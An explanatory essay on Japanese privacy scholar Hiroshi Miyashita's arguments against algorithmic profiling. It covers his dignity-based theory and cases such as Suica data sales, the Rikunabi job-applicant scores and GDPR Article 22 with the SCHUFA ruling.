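# Hiroshi Miyashita on big data, algorithmic profiling and privacy

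## Miyashita, his 2017 book and the terms of the debate

Hiroshi Miyashita (宮下紘) is a Japanese constitutional lawyer at Chuo University in Tokyo who writes about privacy and personal data law. In March 2017 he published a paperback for general readers, *ビッグデータの支配とプライバシー危機*, whose title his university translates as *Control of Big Data and Privacy Crisis*. Big data are large collections of records that companies and public bodies combine and analyse to find patterns and make predictions. One use is profiling, in which a computer evaluates a particular person, for example by estimating whether she will fall ill or repay a loan. In articles and interviews from the years around the book, Miyashita argues that Japan treats privacy too much as good manners and too little as a right, and that people need legal protection against judgements based on data alone.

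### Career

Hiroshi Miyashita received his doctorate in law from Hitotsubashi University in March 2007, according to *MIYASHITA Hiroshi*, Chuo University's running record of his work. Several of his early articles concern the state action doctrine, the part of American constitutional law that determines when constitutional rights bind private parties as well as the government. The same question arises in his later writing on data, which treats both a supermarket and a police force as threats to the same right.

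In 2007 he joined the Cabinet Office, where he was a policy planning specialist in the office for personal information protection, according to the author's note in his later paperback, *The Right of Privacy* (Miyashita, 2021). In an undated Chuo University interview, *A New Frontier of Law for the Problems the Internet Causes*, he recalls having trouble with requests for deletion. Japan's general data protection statute, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), used only the word "request" for deletion. Scholars wrote of a right to deletion, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on one, and the people applying the statute still had to answer each request. He says he learned there that a theory of privacy has to work in an office as well as in a law review.

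He then taught at Surugadai University, spent time at Harvard Law School in 2012, and moved to Chuo in April 2013. He also did research at two Belgian centres of data protection law, the Brussels Privacy Hub and the University of Namur, according to the Privacy Conference 2018 biography *Hiroshi Miyashita*. The research database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists him as a full professor from 2021 in its entry *Miyashita Hiroshi*.

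### The book and its argument

Shueisha, a large Tokyo publisher, brought the book out in its Shueisha Shinsho series. *Shinsho* are small, cheap paperbacks that introduce a subject to general readers. NII lists the book as 256 pages long and as a product of a public research grant that Miyashita held from 2014 to 2016 for work on the theory of information privacy. In his summary of that grant, in Chuo University's record, Miyashita mentions the right to object to profiling and the right to be forgotten (the right to have old personal information removed, above all from search results), so profiling was part of the research behind the book. Neither entry lists the book's chapters or summarises its argument, so they don't establish exactly what it claims.

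The statement of his position closest in date to the book is Miyashita (2018), *Between Human Beings and Data*, a short article published on the university's website on 15 January 2018, ten months after the book. It is evidence of what he thought that winter rather than a summary of the book, but it helps clarify the book's title. The English phrase "control of big data" could mean that people control the data, whereas the article describes data as "gaining control of every aspect of human life".

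The article opens with an ordinary day in which a commuter touches a fare card to the gate, reads the news on a phone, sends messages, likes a friend's photograph and searches for a restaurant. Each act leaves a record, and most people do not know who holds it, for how long, or how it is analysed. This is an old complaint about collection. Miyashita then turns to prediction, describing a shop that infers a pregnancy from purchases and a Chicago police list of the people most likely to kill or die by violence. He also discusses the analysis of social media before elections and the prospect of employers and insurers using genetic data. In these cases someone uses past records to estimate what a person is or will do, and may treat the person accordingly before she has done anything.

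He objects that human beings are the subject and data the object, and that a society that lets data determine how people live has reversed the two. For him, the core of privacy is therefore to prevent "the unauthorized creation of self-portraits using data" and to leave people the right to construct their own selves. He bases this view on the principle of respect for individuals, which he connects with Article 13 of the Japanese constitution. In his account, Europe bases privacy on human dignity and the United States bases it on individual liberty.

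The article claims that today's data predict tomorrow's human beings "with high probability", but it cites only three newspaper reports and no measurement of accuracy, which is thin support for so general a statement. Its moral claim does not depend on this factual one, because an inaccurate profile is as unauthorised as an accurate one and may do its subject more harm.

Miyashita also warns against arguing from mere unease. He thinks Japan has relied on a spirit of etiquette that discourages prying into other people's affairs, and its courts have protected privacy in practice although no article of the constitution names it. Because machines do not pick up etiquette, he asks for legal rights: a right not to be judged by automatic processing alone, limits on how long anyone may keep data, a right to deletion, remedies for discrimination caused by data, and a right to take one's data away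 from a dominant company. In the interview with Chuo University, he says Japan is nearly thirty years behind in privacy legislation. He gives the example of a woman who went to court because Google's Street View showed underwear drying on her balcony. If Japan had had an office to receive such complaints, he says, somebody would probably have considered deleting the image at once.

### Where the book stands among his writings

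Miyashita had been working towards this position for some years. In a 2011 article, *A New Generation of Privacy and Personal Information Protection*, he divided the history of the right to privacy into two generations. The first began in 1890 with the American idea of a right to be let alone, which protected private life from intrusion. The second understood privacy as a person's control over information about herself. He argued that communications technology had developed beyond what the founders of either generation could have foreseen. Profiling illustrates the problem, because a shop can infer that a customer is pregnant without entering her home or being told, leaving her without control over a fact she never disclosed.

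Big data first appeared in Miyashita's titles in 2013, in a July essay on privacy in the big data age and a November essay on using big data while protecting privacy. In August of that year he began a column, "privacy news", in the legal periodical *Toki no Hōrei*, and he had written thirty instalments by January 2016. Their titles, listed in Chuo University's record, show that he chose concrete subjects. The first instalment dealt with a former CIA employee's disclosures about American surveillance, and the second drew lessons from the supply of travel data from Suica, a railway fare card. Later instalments covered face recognition cameras at Osaka Station, electricity meters that reveal a household's habits, the sharing of customer data between Yahoo and a loyalty card scheme, businesses that sell genetic tests, and the publication of the novelist Haruki Murakami's library loans.

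*Restoring the Right to Privacy*, the scholarly counterpart to Miyashita's 2017 paperback, was published by Chuo University Press in July 2015. The 344-page book won the Telecom Social Science Award. Its subtitle, "the collision of freedom and dignity", refers to the American and European reasons for protecting privacy. Miyashita timed his book on the new European regulation for May 2018, the month the regulation began to apply. *The Right of Privacy* followed in February 2021 from Iwanami, another publisher of *shinsho* for general readers. Its first chapter opens with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. According to the library catalogue, the book traces legislation and court decisions to establish what kind of right privacy is.

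### Two laws in transition

The book came out in March 2017, after the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 but before the regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018. The GDPR sets a single body of rules for companies and most public bodies across the Union and gives individuals rights they can enforce. Miyashita told his Japanese readers that it also covers Japanese companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, restricts transfers of personal data to Japan, and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of annual sales. The text was final but had not yet been enforced, so he could present it as a model without having to show that it worked.

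The Diet had passed Japan's own statute, the APPI, in 2003 and amended it heavily in 2015. The amendment took full effect in May 2017, two months after the book came out. Saeki (2015), writing before the bill reached the Diet, describes a plan to let companies pass personal data to others without the individual's consent if they had first processed it so that nobody could identify a specific person. The government wanted both to encourage commercial use of personal data, which enthusiasts were calling the new oil of the internet, and to reassure a public that had just seen a huge leak of customer records from the education company Benesse. The amended statute also came with a new regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC). Later amendments included one in May 2021 that, according to NII Today, brought the public and private sectors under unified rules.

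European and Japanese legislators were thus both writing rules for personal data, but with different aims. In *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Information*, Ōtsuka describes them with a Japanese idiom for people who share a bed but dream different dreams. In this account, EU law tends strongly towards making data protection a human right that outranks economic freedom and can rival freedom of expression. Japan has no internet giants of its own to restrain, and its reforms look like part of the same movement but do not share that ambition.

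Other writers also saw a gap. In January 2017 the philosopher Katō (2017), in *Can the Right to Privacy Solve the Big Data Problem?*, concluded that the classical right to privacy can settle only some of the disputes over big data. That July, Takechi (2017), in *Profiling in the Big Data Age and the Threat to Workers*, reported that employers were beginning to use profiling to manage staff, and that vendors promoted it as a scientific replacement for a boss's subjective opinion. Takechi lists four defects in the method: it is invisible to the worker, treats her as less than an individual, produces uncertain results and takes data out of context. Other countries had started to regulate the practice, but Japan had barely done so. In November, within eight months of Miyashita's book, another constitutional lawyer, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto of Keio University, also published a paperback for general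 readers. Yamamoto (2017), in *Frightening Big Data*, raised much the same worry as Miyashita, warning of a society that sorts people into ever finer types.

### Personal data, profiling and automated decisions

Writers in this debate often use its main terms loosely. Personal data are any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. The GDPR calls that person the data subject. The controller is the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data. Big data need not be personal. A railway can count passengers by the hour without knowing who they are, and a shop can learn from records without names that buyers of certain goods often have a baby some months later. A privacy problem arises when the shop applies that pattern to a customer it can identify, because it then knows, or believes it knows, something about her that is in none of her own records.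 Removing names from the records that supplied the pattern does not protect her from this inference.

Applying a pattern in this way is profiling. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines it as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. The article mentions in particular analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. *Legal Issues of Profiling* (Yamamoto, 2017), a paper for a study group on information law, sets out the three elements that European guidelines of October 2017 found in this definition: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of a human being. Profiling typically involves prediction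 but does not have to. Under those guidelines, merely classifying people by traits such as age or sex could count as profiling. The final version, of February 2018, made this depend on the purpose of the classification.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes with no meaningful human involvement. It often follows from a profile, as when a lender's software computes a credit score and rejects the applicant, but each can occur without the other. If a supermarket's system estimates that a customer is probably pregnant and the estimate stays unused in a database, the supermarket has profiled her without making a decision about her. A speed camera system that measures a car's speed, reads its number plate and triggers a fine without human review makes an automated decision without profiling, because it records one event and does not evaluate the driver's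 character or habits. If the authority tracked the driver for months and set the fine based on what it found, the decision would also involve profiling.

Miyashita himself treats profiling and automated decision-making as the same thing when he writes that the GDPR contains a "right not subject to profiling" and explains it as an objection to automatic determination by algorithms. The provision he has in mind, Article 22, gives people a right against certain purely automated decisions, but it does not cover an estimate that is only kept on file. His own account of privacy goes further than Article 22. If the wrong is drawing someone's portrait from data without her permission, the supermarket has committed it even if it never sends her a coupon.

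## Why profiling and surveillance threaten the person

Miyashita's argument against profiling is spread over articles, slides and an interview from 2018 to 2021. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Combined records reveal or predict things about a person that she never disclosed.
2. Companies and public bodies use these predictions to sort people and to steer what they do.
3. A person whom they treat in this way becomes an object of data processing.
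4. Human dignity forbids treating people as objects.
5. The law should therefore protect the individual in the processing, rather than the data or a private place.

The order of these claims and the "therefore" are a reconstruction. Miyashita makes most of the claims himself in similar words, except for the link between sorting people and turning them into objects. His 2018 article contrasts human subjects with data objects but doesn't explain when a subject becomes an object, and much of the argument depends on that.

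### What ordinary records give away

In the 2018 article, Miyashita describes an American supermarket that links purchases of body lotion, a large bag, health supplements and a lap blanket to pregnancy, and estimates the month of birth. The shop sent coupons for baby clothes to a high school girl, and her father learned of her pregnancy from them. None of the purchases was secret, so a law that protects only secrets would not have helped her.

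*The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) provides better evidence for this first step than Miyashita's newspaper reports. It cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred traits such as religion, income, health and sexual orientation from other data. Researchers using only Facebook likes identified people's race correctly 95 per cent of the time, their political party 85 per cent of the time and their drug use 65 per cent of the time. The last figure is poor for a yes-or-no question. Miyashita's claim that data predict people "with high probability" therefore holds for some traits but not others.

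Miyashita's evidence that companies classify people is stronger than his evidence that they influence them. In Miyashita (2021), *Legal Challenges of AI in Shifting Human Emotions*, an interview for a Japan Science and Technology Agency magazine, he discusses Cambridge Analytica's profiling of voters and says that likes could predict a person's party with 85 per cent accuracy and that targeted advertising could even manipulate how that person voted. But the 85 per cent figure measures how well likes reveal an existing preference, not whether any advertisement changed a vote.

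### Liberty, dignity and respect

Miyashita thinks that Americans, Europeans and Japanese have different reasons for objecting to profiling and surveillance. The American reason is liberty, an objection he traces to Louis Brandeis, the Boston lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who defended the right to be let alone when investigators tapped telephones without a warrant. Brandeis also attacked the "curse of bigness", the harm giant corporations do to markets, and Miyashita suggests that Brandeis may have foreseen the power of companies that collect data on a huge scale. On this view, a wiretap and a dominant website whose terms nobody can refuse both threaten freedom.

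The European reason is dignity, a person's standing as someone whom others may not use as a mere thing. Miyashita explains it through the punch cards on which the Nazis recorded names, languages, hair colour and skin colour to find Jews and murder them. Accurate records were dangerous in the hands of such a state, even without being used to predict anything.

Miyashita (2009) had earlier given a different history of European dignity in *Changing Privacy and Data Protection in Japan*. There he followed the American legal scholar James Whitman, who traced it to a centuries-long revolt against privileges of rank. The harm in Whitman's history is humiliation, rather than persecution. The girl with the coupons suffered something much closer to humiliation, so the example of the punch cards adds little to the case for protecting her.

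Miyashita associates Japan with the word "respect". Article 13 of the constitution begins, in the English text that the University of Tsukuba quotes, "All of the people shall be respected as individuals." The next sentence protects life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness to the extent that this does not interfere with the public welfare. The sentence on respect has no such limit, which makes it a promising basis for a strong right.

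In practice, respect has often meant etiquette. Miyashita reported in 2009 that Mitsubishi UFJ Securities, after leaking the details of about 50,000 customers, apologised in five newspapers and offered each customer 10,000 yen. He thought that Japanese businesses saw the harm in such leaks as a damaged relationship with customers and the community, rather than a loss of control over information. An apology may repair a relationship, but it doesn't help a job applicant who was rejected because of a hidden score and doesn't know she is owed an apology.

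Miyashita sees some overlap among the three traditions. In his summary of a research grant for 2017 to 2019, in Chuo University's record, he finds "a certain consensus" between America and Europe that the human being is the subject and data the object. If he is right, an American could accept his rule about profiling without adopting the European idea of dignity.

### When does a person become an object?

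Miyashita develops the dignity argument in *Human-centric Data Protection Laws and Policies* (online October 2020; *Computer Law & Security Review*, 2021). He starts with the scandal over Rikunabi, a Japanese recruitment site that sold employers predictions about job-hunting students. He then turns to Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty names human dignity as a ground for protecting personal data.

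In his reading, dignity prohibits "instrumental treatment", or using a person as a tool for someone else's purpose, and requires those who process data to put the human being at the centre. He says the treaty targets the processing of personal data on a massive scale, the sorting of individuals and the standardising of personality. One way to understand standardising is that people may start to behave like the type they know a system rewards.

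Miyashita (2019) draws the legal conclusion in *Convention 108+*, a set of slides for a Council of Europe event in November 2019, which calls for "Protection of NOT data NOR place, BUT an individual in the data processing". A rule about places can protect a home but does little for someone in a railway station, and a rule about kinds of data can protect a medical file but may miss an illness inferred from a shopping list. Miyashita's rule would focus on what a company or public body is doing to a person with whatever information it has.

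It is still unclear which kinds of processing turn a person into an object. A doctor who predicts a disease from a patient's records also infers something the patient never disclosed, yet few people would call this an affront to dignity, so prediction alone can't be the wrong. The wrong may depend on whose purpose the prediction serves, which would fit the phrase "instrumental treatment", or on whether the person gave permission, since the 2018 article condemns "unauthorized" portraits.

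Companies usually describe the data they collect in a privacy notice and treat people as having agreed. Solove argues that this agreement can't cover inferences, because they go beyond what the notice disclosed and new methods keep producing inferences that nobody expected. The supermarket's customers thought they were revealing only that they bought soap and lotion. Solove describes the GDPR as requiring people to opt in, which is too simple because the regulation also allows processing on grounds other than consent, but his argument still holds wherever a company relies on consent.

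If people can't foresee what a company will infer about them, they can hardly authorise the profile it builds. On Miyashita's 2018 wording, either nearly all profiling would then be wrong, or it would be acceptable whenever someone has clicked a button. He had already noticed part of this problem in *Thinking local, acting global*, his slides for a Hong Kong meeting, where he asked for an alternative to the "ritual of privacy policy click" (Miyashita, 2017). The dignity version of his argument is stronger, because using someone as a tool can be wrong even if she has clicked, but it needs a clearer test of what counts as using her.

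Solove's other argument supports Miyashita's view. Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive data such as health records. But if a computer can infer pregnancy from soap purchases, records of those purchases can also reveal health, and a complete list of sensitive data would have to be long. This is a good reason to consider what happens to the person as well as the type of data.

### Railway cards and station cameras

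The sale of Suica travel records is one of the best-known Japanese privacy disputes, but it fits the dignity argument less well than one might expect. On 27 June 2013 the electronics company Hitachi announced that it would sell marketing reports based on the fare card's records, which it got from the railway company JR East. According to NLI Research Institute (2013), JR East gave Hitachi the stations where passengers got on and off, the times, the fares, each passenger's sex and year and month of birth, and a code in place of each card number. It supplied no names or contact details. Hitachi used these records to estimate who used a station, how long they stayed and whether they lived or worked nearby, so that its clients could decide where to open shops.

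JR East had not told passengers beforehand. *SUICA scandal and the privacy in the era of Big Data* (2013), a post on a Japanese law blog, notes that passengers at first had no chance to agree or refuse. After the protests, JR East convened a panel of experts, and the interim report, JR East's *Suica に関するデータの社外への提供について* (2014), included a review of the July transfer.

In his Hong Kong slides, Miyashita describes a sale of this kind and asks what rules other countries have for anonymous and pseudonymous data. Pseudonymous records replace each name with a code. The distinction matters because a code can link all the journeys made with one card, and a regular traveller's pattern of journeys may be unique. Katō, the philosopher who doubted in 2017 that the classical right to privacy could settle big data disputes, gives a similar example. Netflix released film ratings without names, and matching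 them with public reviews on another website identified two of the users.

That is a serious risk, but nobody used the Suica reports to treat a particular passenger differently. Hitachi's clients received statistics about stations. JR East wronged passengers by passing on their records without telling them and by exposing them to possible identification. The older idea of privacy as control over one's own information explains why both were wrong.

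Katō thinks the classical right can settle disputes over raw data that help make up someone's personality, such as her address or medical history. He objects that analysis then produces new findings, which he calls metadata, and he sees no way to determine whether these are still information about her. Nor can anyone know in advance what an analysis will find. He therefore proposes "risk communication", in which data users explain the risks and benefits to the people who supply the data and seek their agreement.

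Katō is right about station statistics, since no passenger can plausibly claim a percentage as her own. But when a company applies the finding to an individual, Miyashita's approach focuses on how the company treats her, without having to settle whose information it is. Katō's remedy also has a weakness that he partly concedes. If data users can't foresee the risks either, they have little to communicate.

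Miyashita gives an example of a possible infringement of group privacy. Residents of a *buraku* district, a neighbourhood associated with Japan's former outcaste population, asked for its image to be removed from Google's Street View. A picture of a street can expose everyone who lives there to prejudice, even if it shows no one. The example fits poorly with his own formula, which refers to protecting "an individual".

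In 2013 a plan to use cameras and face recognition to analyse how people moved through the Osaka Station complex provoked such opposition that the organisers postponed it. In the 2021 interview, Miyashita recalls a strong reaction from people who felt that the system would not protect their privacy, though it was unclear which part of it they objected to. He takes this vagueness as a sign that Japan has not worked out what privacy is supposed to protect.

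Miyashita's bookshop example is easier to judge. The shop uses face recognition at its entrance to spot possible shoplifters and shares the information with other stores. It has to identify individuals, whereas the Osaka plan could have worked by counting people. Miyashita asks whether this has different consequences from an ordinary camera. It plainly does, because staff at a shop a customer has never visited may already suspect her. If the original match was wrong, she may never learn why they suspect her.

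In the interview, Miyashita describes an Austrian camera design that blurs faces from the start and removes the blur only after an accident or crime. The design reduces how much cameras expose passers-by, and he doesn't conclude that the cameras must be removed.

### Police, courts and My Number

Miyashita applies the same argument to the state. In his 2018 account, the Chicago police warned people whose data showed that they often visited a certain place at hours when murder was likely. The list covered probable victims as well as probable killers, so a warning might have saved a life, but it might also have marked someone who had done nothing as dangerous. An error by the police is harder to escape than one by a shop that profiles its customers, because residents can't switch to another police force as customers can to another shop.

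Miyashita's tone towards state surveillance has changed. In 2009 he reported without criticism that Japan's Supreme Court had accepted the fingerprinting of foreign residents and a police system for tracing cars. Chuo University's record lists later columns by him, one in 2015 on police use of GPS and another on a ruling against American mass surveillance. In a 2018 book chapter, he examined GPS tracking as a constitutional question.

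In the 2021 interview, Miyashita says a British court ruled in August 2020 that police use of face recognition violated privacy and was unlawful. His summary is broader than the judgment. The Court of Appeal objected to how South Wales Police had used the technology and to how much discretion officers had, but it did not ban police face recognition altogether.

He was less worried about a central database in Japan. When the interviewer mentioned public opposition to My Number, the system that gives every resident an identification number, he replied by discussing smart cities. He said Japan leaves smart cities to local authorities and companies, so there seemed little danger of the state managing everything in one huge data centre, as he thought China was trying to do.

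He has since written about My Number directly, and the title of an October 2024 article connects the health insurance version of the card with "individual dignity". In a statement opposing the abolition of the older insurance card, the Hyogo Bar Association (2024) explains that the new card gives access to an online database. A patient identifies herself by face recognition and taps "agree" on a screen. The clinic or pharmacy can then see three years of her medical information, even if she has come about a cold, and keeps that access for 24 hours without another check.

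Applying Miyashita's argument to this system takes some reconstruction, because the card itself doesn't score or sort anyone. The problem is how patients consent. A patient who wants treatment for a cold must decide with one tap whether to share three years of her medical history, and a pharmacist may learn of a psychiatric diagnosis that has nothing to do with the visit. There may be good medical reasons to share the whole record, such as avoiding dangerous drug combinations, but respect for the individual would at least support letting her choose which parts to show.

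### Machines that read emotions

From January 2020 to September 2023, Miyashita took part in a British and Japanese project on emotion-reading technology in cities. Mantello (2023), who led the project, reported on it in *Emotional AI in Cities*. Emotional AI is software that estimates feelings from signs such as facial expression and tone of voice. It is a good test of Miyashita's position because the person being analysed may have disclosed nothing deliberately, and may not even know what she feels.

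Miyashita gives two examples in the 2021 interview. One is a Japanese university that used the interview software HireVue, which, as he describes it, analyses more than 1,500 points on an applicant's face to judge whether she is telling the truth. The other is a taxi system that estimated a passenger's age and sex from her face to choose which advertisements to show her on a screen.

Miyashita presents no evidence that software can detect honesty in a face. If it can't, that is reason enough for the university to stop using it, without any appeal to dignity. His argument matters more if the software works. An applicant can choose what to say in an interview, but she has little control over small movements of her eyes and mouth, so a machine that reads them takes away her control over how she presents herself. This is close to what he means by the right to construct one's own self.

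The taxi system could choose an advertisement without knowing or storing the passenger's name, so a law that protects only identifiable people might not apply to it. Under Miyashita's formula, she is still an individual whom a machine has sorted. But the only consequence is a different advertisement, and a shop assistant makes the same guess about age and sex at a glance. If this sorting violates her dignity, so do many ordinary interactions. The argument needs some way to judge how much is at stake, and Miyashita's examples, which range from a taxi screen to Auschwitz, don't provide one.

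Workplace cases fall between those extremes. In the title of a December 2024 article in *The Psychologist*, Miyashita and four co-authors warned that neurotechnology and emotional AI are creating "a New Kind of Line Manager". An employee can't easily avoid a manager's camera, and a false reading of her mood could affect her job.

### Is dignity a foreign import?

An obvious objection is that Miyashita wants to govern Japan with a European idea. Capurro points out in *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective* that the Western debate on privacy presupposes notions such as autonomy and inviolable human dignity. A society that doesn't share these notions might have no reason to accept the debate's conclusions.

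In 2009 Miyashita was sympathetic to this view. He wrote that Asian people had formerly regarded privacy as a sign of selfishness, and he cited the Japanese motto *messhi hōkō*, which calls for sacrificing private interests for the public. He concluded that the task was "not to realize the universal values of privacy" but to tolerate cultural differences while writing rules for data that cross borders. By 2020 he was arguing that Convention 108+ has a universal value because of its commitment to human dignity. He held that laws are local but the basic relationship between humans and machines is the same everywhere.

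Part of his answer is that the supposed cultural gap is exaggerated. His 2019 slides cite Adams, Murata and Orito (2009). *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy* calls it an "academic myth" that the Japanese lack a sense of privacy, and traces the myth back at least to 1946, when the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote about the thin walls of Japanese houses. The protests over Suica and Osaka Station are also evidence against this myth.

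Miyashita also answers that Japan can adapt the idea. In his slides he writes that "European flavored" dignity has been "spiced in Japan", and he cites the government's 2019 principles for human-centric AI as a sign that people there will accept it. This is weak evidence. In an interview two years later, Miyashita himself observes that Europeans who say "human-centric" are thinking of dignity and humanity, while in Japan he hears about not depending too much on machines or becoming addicted to games. People in Europe and Japan may therefore agree on the phrase but disagree about what it requires.

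Japan's constitution gives Miyashita a firmer basis for his argument. It includes respect for individuals in Article 13 and dignity in Article 24, which deals with marriage and the family. His website lists the difference between these two terms as a subject of his current research. Japanese lawyers can cite their own constitution for both terms instead of a European treaty. They would still have to persuade courts that a promise to respect people as individuals limits what a computer may infer about them.

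## Article 22 and decisions made by machine alone

One of the rights Miyashita calls for in his 2018 article, not to be judged by automatic processing alone, already exists in Europe as Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2019 he presented the Rikunabi scandal to a Council of Europe audience. The case is a good test of Article 22 because it isn't obvious that the provision would have protected the students.

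### What the article covers

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or withdrawing a welfare benefit has legal effects. Refusing someone a loan, a job or a university place may leave her legal rights unchanged, but it counts as similarly significant under European guidelines.

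"Solely" is the hardest word in the article to apply. If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, a company could avoid it by having a clerk approve the computer's decisions without reviewing them. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, who wrote *Frightening Big Data*, discusses this problem in a later article, *A Governance of "Automated Decision-making"* (2019). He explains that under the guidelines a reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data, but he adds that it remains unclear how much the reviewer has to do. A bank officer who reads every file but follows the computer's score 99 times out of 100 would be a difficult case.

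A controller may take a purely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has given explicit consent. When the decision is based on contract or consent, the controller must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Silveira (2023), in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling*, argues that the same safeguards should apply when a law authorises the decision, because Article 22 is meant to guarantee that a human being assesses the individual case.

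A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and genetic data. Even under an exception, an automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards. Yamamoto asks whether this also bars the use of data that stand in for a sensitive trait. In an example he takes from two American scholars, a hiring model learns that musical taste correlates with both job performance and race. Deleting race from the records would not solve the problem, and the employer might discover it only after using the model for some time.

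In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that member states appeared to have dropped the change from their compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions GDPR amendments on sensitive data and AI training but none to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could start, so the 2016 text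 of Article 22 remained in force.

### When a score counts as a decision

Companies often buy scores from other companies, which makes it hard to say which company made the decision. In the case Silveira describes, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender a score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the lender refused her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general principles of the calculation, but withheld the data it had used and how it had weighted them, claiming that the method was a trade secret.

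The lender couldn't explain her score. The agency could, but it would have had no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions if the lender alone had made a decision.

The EU Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). It held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a low score. The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which binds the controller even if nobody invokes it.

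Before the judgment, Silveira warned that the words "draws strongly", from an adviser's opinion to the Court, could greatly reduce the effect of the ruling, but the Court kept them. A score that a company consults but often overrides may therefore fall outside Article 22, and a rejected applicant will rarely know how closely the company followed the score.

### The right to object and Convention 108+

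Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to profiling, even if no decision follows. It applies when a controller relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests. If someone objects, the controller must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and it must always stop if the profiling is for direct marketing. The girl who received baby clothes coupons could have used this right, but only after learning that the supermarket was profiling her.

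Article 9 of Convention 108+ gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant, purely automated decision unless someone considers her views. It makes an exception for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, but not for those based on contract or consent. It is weaker than Article 22 in that a controller can comply by considering her views. It also entitles her to learn the reasoning behind data processing when someone applies the results to her, even if a human makes the final decision.

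In his 2019 slides, Miyashita includes both Convention rights in his comparison of the treaty with the APPI. Under the heading "Automated decision", he quotes the phrase "a giant sleeping in the EU Directive". The Directive, the 1995 law that preceded the GDPR, already contained a right of this kind. He also quotes a warning that stored images of people made from data threaten human dignity. That concern about unauthorised portraits fits the right to object better than it fits Article 22.

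### The Rikunabi scores

In March 2018 Recruit Career, the company that ran the Rikunabi site, launched a trial service called Rikunabi DMP Follow, which estimated how likely an applicant was to withdraw or to decline a job offer. The company explained the method in its statement of 26 August 2019, *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding "Rikunabi DMP Follow"*. For each client, it built a model from the browsing and other Rikunabi activity of the previous year's applicants who had withdrawn or declined. It then applied the model to current applicants' activity.

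Each student received a score from 0 to 1, which the company could also present as stars. In its sample report, scores of 0.23 and 0.4 both correspond to two stars. The company said the score represented a probability, but warned that 0.4 did not mean a 40 per cent chance of declining. A recruiter could easily have misunderstood the score.

Miyashita takes his main figures from the company. It had scored 74,878 students, 12,330 from the site for 2019 graduates and 62,548 from the site for 2020 graduates. It had passed on the data of 7,983 students without the necessary consent. Thirty-eight companies had contracts and 34 received scores. Miyashita names Toyota and Honda among the clients and gives the price as 4 to 5 million yen. A newspaper editorial translated in Japan Press Weekly's *Rules on companies' customer profiling necessary to safeguard privacy* (2019) gives the same price but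 says that 38 companies used the service, which is the number that had contracts.

The PPC acted again on 4 December, fifteen days after Miyashita's talk. According to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019), the second action dealt with the parts of the service that the August action had not covered. The announcement gave no new number of students, so the figure of 7,983 is the PPC's August finding, not a final count of everyone whose data the company mishandled.

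Before March 2019, employers sent Recruit Career their own applicant numbers and cookie data, small identifiers that a website stores in a browser. Recruit Career returned a score for each number, and the employer matched it to a name. From March 2019, employers sent the applicants' names, and Recruit Career decided only then that it needed the students' consent to pass on the scores. Under both arrangements, the employer ended up with a prediction about a named student. The GDPR would probably treat both as profiling.

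### Would Article 22 have protected the students?

Recruit Career calculated the scores and the employers chose whom to hire. Before *SCHUFA*, Recruit Career could have argued that it had made no decision. Under the judgment, its scoring would count as a decision if the employers drew strongly on the scores.

It is uncertain whether they did. Recruit Career made its clients agree not to use the scores for selection, and says its sales staff checked how clients used them both before and after delivery. If the clients kept to the agreement, a recruiter might only have telephoned a student who seemed likely to go elsewhere, which is less significant than a rejection. But an employer with a limited number of offers has a reason to avoid people who will probably decline them. To find out, an investigator would have had to compare the scores with the hiring results.

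Human involvement raises the same problem. Recruiters presumably read the reports, but that alone would not take a rejection outside Article 22. A recruiter would also need to have considered the rest of the application and been able to disregard the score. If she automatically rejected every three-star applicant, the decision would in effect be automated. The third element is easier to establish, since the guidelines count the loss of a job opportunity as a significant effect.

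The exceptions for contract and law offer Recruit Career little help. Employers had hired graduates for decades without these scores, so the scores were hardly necessary for a contract. Japanese employment law did not authorise them either. The Tokyo Labour Bureau found that the service violated the Employment Security Act, according to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019).

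The remaining exception is consent. The company did not get consent from the 7,983 students because some pages of the site did not show the updated privacy policy. But that policy said only that the company might use their activity to provide employers with "information that supports recruiting activities", and that the information would not be used for selection. It did not mention predicting whether they would decline a job. Showing the policy on every page would have fixed the technical error, but the students still would not have explicitly consented to an automated decision.

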